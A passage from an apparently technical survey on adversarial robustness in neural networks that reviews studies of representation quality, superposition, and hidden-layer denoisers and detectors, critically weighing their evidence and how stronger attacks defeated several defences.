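Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019), in *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, use a test called Raw Zero-Shot, which doesn't require anyone to choose concepts. They remove one of the $N$ classes from the training data, train a network on the rest, and then show it only images of the missing class. The network has to spread its output probabilities over the classes it knows. If it has learned general features, it might classify a giant panda as roughly 60% bear and 39% zebra. They repeat this for every class and compute two scores, with lower being better for both.

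The Davies–Bouldin Metric (DBM) measures how tightly the outputs cluster. With $z_j$ as the output for the $j$-th of $n$ images and $G$ as the average output,

$$\mathrm{DBM} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |z_j - G|^2}$$

The Amalgam Metric (AM) compares the outputs with those of an ordinary network that was trained on all the classes. The researchers drop the ordinary network's output for the class in question and rescale the rest. If $H'$ is the sum of these outputs over all the images and $H$ is the corresponding sum for the network that never saw the class,

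$$\mathrm{AM} = \frac{\|H' - H\|_1}{N-1}$$

Kotyan and colleagues then correlated each class's score with the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations that attacks made to its images. They did this for every combination of 12 networks and five attacks, giving 60 correlations per score. Each correlation is across the ten classes of one network, so it does not compare architectures. The table shows the PGD correlations for five of the CIFAR-10 networks.

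| Network | DBM | AM | Correlation of DBM with perturbation size | Correlation of AM with perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 0.43 | 386 | −0.49 | 0.73 |
| LeNet | 0.54 | 474 | −0.66 | 0.25 |
| WideResNet | 0.58 | 660 | −0.75 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16 | 0.61 | 646 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| ResNet | 0.64 | 655 | −0.76 | 0.57 |

All 60 DBM correlations are negative, so classes with tighter clusters tended to need larger perturbations, as the researchers expected, but only 11 are statistically significant at the 5% level. The 36 significant AM correlations are positive. If a larger perturbation means a class is harder to attack, classes with worse AM scores tended to be more robust, which is the opposite of the hypothesis. Kotyan and colleagues nevertheless read both results as evidence of a strong link between representation quality and attacks.

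Even if the correlation were consistent, designers could not use it to decide what to build. Some classes may be easier than others, which could affect both the score and the perturbation size. A network can also improve its score in useless ways, such as by confidently labelling every unseen image "cat", which would give it a perfect DBM of zero.

Kotyan and colleagues also found that several defences improved the scores, but this is weak evidence because adversarial training was not among them. Thermometer encoding improved ResNet's AM from 655 to 635 but worsened its DBM from 0.64 to 0.71. Athalye and colleagues had already broken that encoding. To justify a design rule, someone would need to train networks to improve the score, hold everything else fixed, and find that they withstand strong attacks better.

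### When movement and accuracy give different rankings

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Three had standard training, and the other 45 had adversarial training, one for each combination of three training methods, five perturbation budgets and three random seeds. For each network, the researchers measured how far an attack moved the last hidden representation of an image, divided by the typical distance between two clean images. A displacement of 0.1 means the attack moved the representation by a tenth of that distance.

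All the attacks took a single step along the gradient $g$ of the loss and differed only in how they scaled it:

$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

The sign attack is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, usually called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$. The attack that Ismalej and colleagues call ℓ∞ moves only the pixel with the largest gradient by $\varepsilon$ and all the others by less, so it is far weaker at the same nominal budget.

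When the researchers tested each defended network on the attack it had trained against, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy. Yet at the three larger budgets, their representations moved the most of any defended network's, with an average displacement of 0.233 across the three attacks at the largest budget. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry capture different aspects of robustness. Their own accuracy figures for the largest budget suggest a simpler explanation for most of the disagreement:

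| Training | Accuracy lost to its own attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under ℓ2 | Accuracy under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 53.3% | 38.9% | 75.6% |
| ℓ2 | 39.8 points | 48.5% | 49.9% | 75.8% |
| ℓ∞ | 17.3 points | 19.2% | 24.8% | 74.1% |
| Standard | – | 3.8% | 9.2% | 51.4% |

The ℓ∞-trained networks looked best because they were given the easiest test. When every network was given the same attack, they ranked last among the defended networks, which agrees with the displacement ranking. Under every attack, the undefended networks' representations moved at least as far as those of any defended network.

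Reducing displacement does not always bring a proportional gain in accuracy, because accuracy depends less on how far a representation moves than on whether it crosses a class boundary. Under FGSM at the largest budget, ℓ∞ training gave more than half of FGSM training's reduction in displacement but only about a quarter of its accuracy benefit.

The evidence is also limited because the networks have only two small hidden layers and were trained on just 1,000 images. The researchers measured displacement after compressing the representations to three coordinates, which can itself change distances. Single-step attacks such as FGSM are also weak, and the FGSM-trained networks' representations might not stay stable under PGD, which defeated networks that Mądry and colleagues trained similarly.

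### Looking for the path or layer at fault

Displacement in the last hidden layer does not show which part of the network caused it. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) uses an architecture that makes the cause easier to trace. In many networks, a unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so each unit acts as a gate that is open or closed. The paper's Deep Linearly Gated Network separates the gates from the rest of the computation. A purely linear "feature network" reads the image and sets the gates. A "value network" receives the same input for every image and computes the prediction through whichever gates are open, so an attacker can change the prediction only by changing the gates.

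Because the feature network is linear, the researchers can merge its layers and describe each gate by one weight vector $w$ and one offset $p$. The gate is open when $w \cdot x + p$ is positive, so its boundary is a flat surface in the space of images, and an image's distance from that boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x + p|}{\|w\|_2}$$

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), adversarial training placed many gates' boundaries farther from the images, and attacks flipped fewer gates. Disabling the gates with the most distant boundaries sharply reduced the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on both attacked and clean images.

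The researchers also measured how much images of different classes share open paths through the network. In networks that separate 3s from 8s, an attack multiplied this overlap by about 5.7 if the network had standard training, but raised it by only about 15% if it had adversarial training.

Distance from the boundary comes closer to being a design target than a correlation across classes does, because the geometry explains why increasing it should help. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, then $w\cdot x+p$ can change by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and a gate farther from zero than that cannot flip. But Rao and colleagues did not build a defence on this principle. The fully connected MNIST network whose boundaries they analysed also had much lower clean accuracy after adversarial training (66.4%) than after standard training (97.7%).

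Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, went one step further and changed the network in response to a diagnosis. Their method, InterpretGAN, trains an image generator for each layer. The generator turns the layer's hidden representation into a natural-looking image that keeps the features the network uses for classification. Feeding the generated image back into the network shows whether the representation at that layer still leads to the right class. If $\mathrm{Acc}_i$ is the accuracy on images generated from layer $i$ under attack, the vulnerability of each layer after the first is

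$$\mathrm{Vul}_i = \mathrm{Acc}_{i-1} - \mathrm{Acc}_i$$

For a standard MNIST network, accuracy was 52.6% after the first layer, about 26% after the second and 9.9% after the fourth. For an adversarially trained network, it was 95.1% after the first layer and 89.5% after the last. Much of the damage in the standard network therefore appears early, whereas *Ensemble everything everywhere* found damage only in the last layers. The studies used different networks, attacks and tools. A generator that must produce a natural-looking digit may turn an ambiguous representation into a clear example of the wrong digit.

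Two of the vulnerable layers contained max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Under attack, the position of the largest value changed in 40.9% of blocks in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second. Zheng and colleagues therefore replaced max pooling with average pooling, which uses all four values, and repeated the adversarial training. Robust accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack rose from 81.98% to 87.48% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 45.69% to 47.09% for one architecture and from 51.65% to 52.59% for another.

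Each pair of networks differs only in its pooling, so the comparison isolates the effect of pooling. Masked gradients probably don't explain the gains, because average pooling passes gradients to all four values instead of one. But the gains on CIFAR-10 are only about one point, and Zheng and colleagues tested them only with FGSM and variants of PGD. A stronger set of attacks could erase them.

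## Superposition as an explanation of vulnerability

Probes and similarity measures can show where an attack disturbs a network, but not why changing each pixel by a few intensity levels disturbs it so much. One proposed reason is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then overlap, so an attacker can change one feature a lot by slightly changing many others that overlap with it. If this is the main cause of adversarial examples, designers should try to reduce the overlap.

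### Features as directions

Research on superposition usually assumes that a network represents a feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The hidden representation is then a weighted sum of $k$ features:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i f_i + b$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the current input, $f_i$ is its direction (a vector of length 1) and $b$ is a constant offset. A later layer can read feature $j$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $f_j$. Leaving out the offset, the result is

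$$f_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The second term is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are orthogonal (at right angles), but a layer with $n$ dimensions can have at most $n$ orthogonal directions. A layer that represents more than $n$ features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

Superposition can work well on ordinary inputs because any one image contains few of the possible features. For example, a layer with 100 dimensions might represent 400 features as random directions, which typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. If four other features are present at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and typically shift the reading of the target feature by about 0.2. The network can remove most of this interference by subtracting a constant such as 0.3 and setting negative results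 to zero.

An attacker can activate features in combinations that natural images never contain. Suppose the attacker can change the feature strengths by a total of 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Spending all of it on one other feature moves the target by only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Spread over the other 399 features, the same budget changes each by about 0.025. The attacker raises the features that overlap positively with the target and lowers those that overlap negatively, so all the contributions add up:

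$$399 \times 0.025 \times 0.1 \approx 1.0$$

That is 20 times the effect of using one other feature, and twice the 0.5 the attacker would get by changing the target feature itself. The best attack combines both and moves the target by about 1.1. In general, the largest change an attacker can cause grows roughly with the square root of the number of features per dimension.

A real attacker controls pixels, so this works only if small pixel changes can produce the required mix of feature changes. But in a real network with many layers, errors from one layer can add to the interference in the next.

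### Toy models with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea in networks small enough for every feature to be known. The input $x$ is a list of feature strengths. The network compresses it into $m$ hidden units, then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The first row of $W^\top W$ shows how each input feature affects the first output. Without superposition, it is $(1, 0, 0, 0, \ldots)$. With superposition, it looks more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \ldots)$, and each $\epsilon$ lets an attacker change the first output by changing another input feature. More training data would not necessarily remove these entries, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

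The researchers varied how rarely features appear, since networks represent more features when each one is rare. They measured superposition as features per dimension, $\|W\|_F^2/m$, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. The sum is roughly the number of features represented, because each represented feature has a column of length about 1 in $W$, while a dropped feature has a column near zero.

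Attacks could change the input by up to 10% of the average input norm. Gradient-based attacks worked poorly on the sparsest networks because most outputs were zero and had no gradient, a problem known as gradient masking, so Elhage and colleagues calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input norm. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition matters for adversarial examples in practice.

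Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units, they tested whether changing superposition affects robustness and vice versa.

They varied superposition by training 30 networks on data in which each feature appeared in anywhere from all of the inputs to a tenth of them. They then used a one-step gradient attack, adding a little noise to get around gradient masking. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks had arranged their features in opposite pairs.

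To change robustness, they trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks had fewer features per dimension than networks with standard training on equally sparse data. In one pair they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard network.

The first intervention also changes the test data, because networks trained on sparse inputs are tested on sparse inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, since fewer active features give an attack less to exploit. They also repeated the original experiment with attacks calculated from the weights, and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features per dimension. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities are calculated from the same matrix $W$ and simple algebra links them when the features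 are evenly spread.

Less predictably, adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. The number of features packed into a layer therefore doesn't fully explain robustness, and their arrangement seems to matter too.

### Sparse autoencoders as a measuring tool

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so researchers estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate model that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from it:

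$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b), \qquad h' = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z$$

Training minimises $\|h-h'\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second favours using few features. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is an estimated feature direction. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries of $z$.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. They compared four versions that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, where 0 means standard training. With the same number of active features (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer and less entangled features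 should be easier to reconstruct.

In real networks, the researchers could change robustness and measure a proxy for superposition, but they had no way to change superposition and measure robustness. Adversarial training may affect both independently.

Even the link from robustness to superposition depends on using reconstruction error as a proxy for it. Gorton and Lewis could not think of any change other than reduced superposition that would lower this error. But adversarial training might concentrate the variation in the activations along fewer directions, which would make the activations easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

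They also counted active features. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase under PGD is consistent with an attack that nudges many features at once, but unfamiliar activations may also cause an autoencoder to activate many features, whatever made them unfamiliar.

A sparse autoencoder's output also partly reflects its own training objective. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two orthogonal features, which are therefore not in superposition. If the second feature appears only when the first does, the sparsity penalty favours a single entry for the pair, and the entry for the first feature is inactive whenever both are present. Autoencoders can also split one feature into several or merge several into one. On several common evaluations, autoencoders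 whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones.

### Attacks that exploit interference

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) does not use sparse autoencoders in its main experiments. It studies the output layer, where each class $c$ has a known direction $w_c$, the row of weights that turns the last hidden representation into that class's score.

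Their toy task gives the network some evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The researchers can therefore recompute the correct label after an attack and exclude cases where the attack really changed the class. A linear encoder $W_e$ compresses the evidence into $m$ dimensions. The ℓ2-bounded perturbation that most raises the score of the target class $t$ relative to that of the source class $s$ is

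$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

In the trained networks, the encoder stores the evidence for each class along roughly the direction that the output layer reads for that class. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for any class $c$ in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$. If all the directions are orthogonal, only the evidence for the source class $s$ and the target class $t$ changes.

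Suppose a network has three classes in two dimensions, with $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$, and an attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. The best attack moves the input along $w_2 - w_1 = (-1, 1)$, and the evidence for each class changes in proportion to the dot product of that vector with the class's direction. The dot product is −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 2. If $w_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$, the dot product for class 3 is 0, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for it. If $w_3 = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the dot product is −1.41, so the attack changes the evidence for class 3 the most, even though the attacker is only trying to turn class 1 into class 2. Both networks have the same number of classes and dimensions, so only the arrangement of the directions explains the difference.

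PGD found perturbations that closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. In a linear network, this is close to guaranteed, because the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between two class scores. The controls are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In a separate test, the researchers changed the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy:

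| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Crowding sharply reduces robustness at both widths. The wider network does better in every column but the first, so crowding is not the only factor.

Interference could also explain why an attack built for one network often fools another. Separately trained networks arranged their classes differently when the evidence for different classes was independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When strong correlations in the data pushed the networks towards the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

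The researchers then studied vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output layer to force the class directions to overlap. When an attack made one network label a truck as a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. Across successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, the predicted and actual effects on the uninvolved classes had a correlation of 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one.

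Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can produce the same pattern as a narrow layer. It reduced the number of directions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The high correlations do not show that the overlap made the attacks succeed. With two dimensions, all ten class scores are weighted sums of the same two numbers, so an attack on one score can hardly avoid moving the others. A more direct test is whether robust accuracy improves when the layer widens and the overlap falls:

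| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlap fell by about four-fifths, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points, even at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. Among the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly afterward fell from about 20% to 15%.

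Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. Accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, while robust accuracy stayed nearly flat. But removing most of the overlap between class directions did not make the network robust. Earlier layers may still contain plenty of overlap, which widening the last layer does not remove. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

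### When adversarial training adds features

If vulnerability comes from superposition, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* and found that it often fails.

They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation across many inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

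$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give $F = 4$. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values that the researchers calculated from the networks' weights.

They then trained several kinds of network with PGD on pictures of digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. On tasks with two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features up to twofold. With ten classes, it often reduced the number by up to 60%. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the effective number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. The rise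 in the deep layers disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one short of capacity has to drop some. Some three-class tasks don't fit this account, because mild adversarial training added features while stronger training removed them. The researchers have no explanation for this.

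The result seems to conflict with what Gorton and Lewis found in the same kind of network, but both findings could hold, because a network could use more features and still have activations that are easier to reconstruct. Interference depends on how much the feature directions overlap, which neither measure captures. The value of $F$ also varies with the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons.

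### Fewer features to pack

Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) offers an explanation for why adversarial training sometimes reduces superposition. It combines the idea of superposition with Ilyas and colleagues' account of robust and non-robust features. In this explanation, a feature that an attacker can easily change does more harm than good during adversarial training, so the network drops it and has fewer features to pack together.

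Elimadi uses the same toy network with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and counts a feature as dropped if its column in $W$ is shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features than the standard ones at all four sparsity levels tested. However, Elimadi chose those levels from the range where this difference appears consistently.

In a second experiment, Elimadi set in advance which features would be robust by multiplying 30 of them by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level. The standard networks dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

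The set-up makes this striking match easy to achieve. The attack budget, a tenth of the average input norm, is about 1 or slightly more, while no weak feature exceeds 0.2. The attacker can therefore swamp any weak feature, and the network loses little by dropping them. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, non-robust features can be highly predictive of the label, so dropping them hurts accuracy. The toy network also reconstructs its input instead of classifying it, so it has no label to predict.

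If Elimadi is right, lower superposition may be a by-product of robustness. Adversarial training would work by removing fragile features, and the remaining features would overlap less because there are fewer of them. A designer who separated the features without removing the fragile ones would gain less robustness than the correlation between low superposition and robustness suggests. But this account doesn't explain the wide networks in which adversarial training added features.

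### Simple representations and small circuits

Robust networks may have simpler representations without being simpler to understand as a whole. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026) examines this distinction in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi continued training one copy of the trained model normally and others on a mix of clean and attacked text. The attack used ten steps of PGD on the vectors that represent the words.

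The main comparison is between the normal copy, whose loss rose by 1.64 under attack, and the most robust copy, whose loss rose by 0.36. Both completed sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with the right name more than 99% of the time, so any difference in their internals is not due to one being better at this task.

The robust model's representations were simpler. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer features were active on the task (1,196 against 1,612). Its activations also varied mostly along fewer directions. Elimadi takes this as confirmation that doesn't depend on an autoencoder, but it also supports the alternative explanation for the lower reconstruction error, which requires no change in overlap.

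A circuit is a subset of the network's connections that reproduces a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, Elimadi kept its connections at their normal values and set all the others to the values they take when the names are swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the original behaviour that remains. The table shows how many of the 32,491 connections each model needed.

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
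|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model had a simpler representation, but its circuit was no smaller at 70% or 85%. It did need far fewer connections at 90% and 95%, where the account is nearly complete. That difference also held for the other robust versions and for a pair of models trained on different text. The counts come from a coarse grid, so two circuits both listed at 1,000 connections may differ in size.

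These results add to the evidence that adversarial training can make a network easier to analyse, at least for one task in one small language model. They don't show whether simplifying a network's representation would make the network robust.

### Width, sparsity and orthogonal features

The most obvious way to reduce overlap is to make layers wider. In the toy classifier, giving every class its own dimension stopped the attacks completely. But a toy task has a fixed list of features, while a real network can use extra width to store more features. The wide networks of Bereska and colleagues did this under adversarial training. In the vision transformers, widening the last layer reduced the overlap, but the network was still vulnerable.

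Sparsity could increase or reduce robustness, depending on what is sparse. If features are rare in the data, a network is more likely to pack them together, which increases overlap. If a layer lets only a few units be active at once, an attacker may have fewer small contributions to add up. The superposition account gives some reason to try such layers, but their robustness has to be tested against attacks designed for them.

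A designer could also force feature directions to be orthogonal. Stevinson and colleagues did this for one class in their toy network, and attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class. But a layer can hold only as many orthogonal features as it has dimensions, so the network needs more width or has to drop features that help its accuracy. Orthogonality also doesn't stop an attacker from acting on the target directly. In the example with 400 features, it would lower the attacker's greatest effect on the target from about 1.1 to 0.5, which may still be enough for an attack to succeed if the feature is fragile.

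None of these studies made a real network substantially more robust by directly reducing superposition. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a network of fixed capacity can become more robust by reducing overlap. They also describe a related intervention by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. This lowered measures of how many features share a neuron and improved accuracy. But random splits worked almost as well, and the reported gain does not include resistance to attacks.

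Some of the tools for a direct test already exist. Bereska and colleagues suggest measuring the robustness of networks with activation functions designed to limit superposition. They also found that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, cut the effective number of features by up to half in small networks. Tests using either method would need strong attacks, because an activation function that limits superposition could also mask gradients.

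## Detectors and classifiers built on hidden layers

Removing superposition would mean changing how a network stores its features. Researchers have also tried easier fixes that leave the trained network mostly unchanged and use its hidden layers to clean an attacked image, reject it, or recover the right label.

### Cleaning the image

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) placed a denoiser in front of an ImageNet classifier. A denoiser is a network that takes an altered image and tries to output the clean original. Their first version learned to minimise the pixel error between its output and the clean image. It removed about 62% of that error from images attacked at 16/255, but the classifier's accuracy on those images fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

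To find out why, they measured how far each layer's representation was from its clean value:

$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1}$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the representation of the clean image at layer $l$, and $x_p$ is the altered image. The small error left after denoising grew from layer to layer, which Liao and colleagues called error amplification. By the top layer it was close to the error in attacked images that had not been denoised, and much larger than the error from random noise.

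Their remedy was to train the denoiser on the error in a late layer instead of the error in the pixels. If $\hat x$ is the denoised image, the new loss is

$$L = \|f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

With the logits as the chosen layer, accuracy at 16/255 rose to 69.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. The denoised images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones, because the denoiser removed part of the attack but also added perturbations that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer. A version of this defence placed first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, where it faced attacks submitted by other teams.

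None of these attacks used the denoiser's gradients. Liao and colleagues called some of them white-box, but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" was more accurate because the attacks targeted only the classifier. Since the denoiser is differentiable, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, a quarter of the largest in the original tests, accuracy fell to 0% and the classifier assigned every image to the attacker's chosen class.

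The classifier does amplify errors, and the denoiser did not reduce this amplification. The denoiser learned to correct the kinds of perturbation in its training set, but it and the classifier together form a longer network, which can amplify other small perturbations just as badly.

### Detecting attacks from hidden layers

A detector only has to flag suspicious inputs, so that the system can withhold its answer or refer the input to a person. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to an inner layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They froze the classifier and trained the small network to tell clean images from attacked copies. The small network's accuracy was above 90% for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 10%, although people could not see the perturbations.

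Metzen and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the detector together. Each step of the attack moved the pixels partly in the direction that fooled the classifier and partly in the direction that fooled the detector. With the right mix, the detector's accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Training the detector against such attacks brought its accuracy back above 70%.

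Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked the detector without that extra training. Even an attack that ignored it did well: the best detector they could train caught 81% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones. To evade it deliberately, they treated "attacked" as an eleventh class. If $Z_i$ are the classifier's ten logits and $D$ is the detector's output, which is positive when it reports an attack, the eleventh logit is

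$$Z_{11} = (D+1)\,\max_i Z_i$$

Suppose the highest of the ten logits is 8, for "car". If $D = 0.5$, the eleventh logit is 12, so "attacked" wins. If $D = -0.5$, the eleventh logit is 4, so "car" wins. Any attack that makes "car" win over all ten alternatives therefore fools both networks. The attack succeeded, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations rose only from 0.169 to 0.227, still too small for people to see.

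The same paper defeated nine other detectors, including two more that read hidden layers. One of these relied on the assumption that an attacked image's last hidden representation would be unusual for its predicted class, but on CIFAR-10 the attacked image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time. Another detector, which examined the pixels, relied on a quirk of MNIST. The borders of MNIST digits are almost always exactly black, and ordinary attacks made them slightly lighter, a signal that was absent on CIFAR-10.

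### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at how an image's neighbours are spaced in each layer. In a space with $m$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^m$. With many dimensions, most of the neighbours therefore lie at nearly the same distance. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest of $k$ neighbours, the estimated dimension is

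$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of about 1.7, while distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. Ma and colleagues expected higher estimates for attacked images because a perturbation pushes an image off the surface where natural images lie, so its neighbours come from several different regions.

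The detector combined dimension estimates from all layers. On CIFAR-10, it scored an attacked image higher than an unattacked one 98.9% of the time against a strong optimisation attack, and 82.4% of the time against the one-step attack. An attack that included the dimension estimate in its loss failed on at least 95.7% of images.

Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector by raising the confidence setting of the optimisation attack, which they computed on the classifier alone. This setting is how far the target class's logit must exceed the others before the attack stops. At the lowest setting, the image is only just misclassified. At higher confidence, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell to 5%. A barely misclassified image probably sits between two classes, with neighbours from both, while a confidently misclassified one sits among images of the target class. If so, the detector had learned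 to recognise a pattern specific to one attack setting. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also found the measure ineffective on adversarial examples computed on a different network.

Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend the detector as a defence, and their paper presents it mainly as a way to study adversarial examples. Still, Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack failed against the detector and a simpler attack succeeded, which shows that a failed adaptive attack can be weak evidence of robustness.

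### Detection through named attributes

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) used interpretability more directly. They searched a face-recognition network for neurons that respond to attributes such as eyes, noses and mouths. They then copied the network, strengthened those neurons in the copy and weakened the others, and flagged any image on which the copy and the original disagreed. They reasoned that people recognise a face by its features, while an attack works through neurons that don't correspond to such features.

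Carlini replied in 2019 that even attacks computed without knowledge of the detector reduced its detection rate to 0%, provided the attacker would accept any wrong identity. The assumption behind the detector was doubtful from the start, because Dong and colleagues had found that an attack can activate a unit that seems to stand for a concept even when the image does not contain it. Strengthening such units can therefore strengthen the attack too.

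### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

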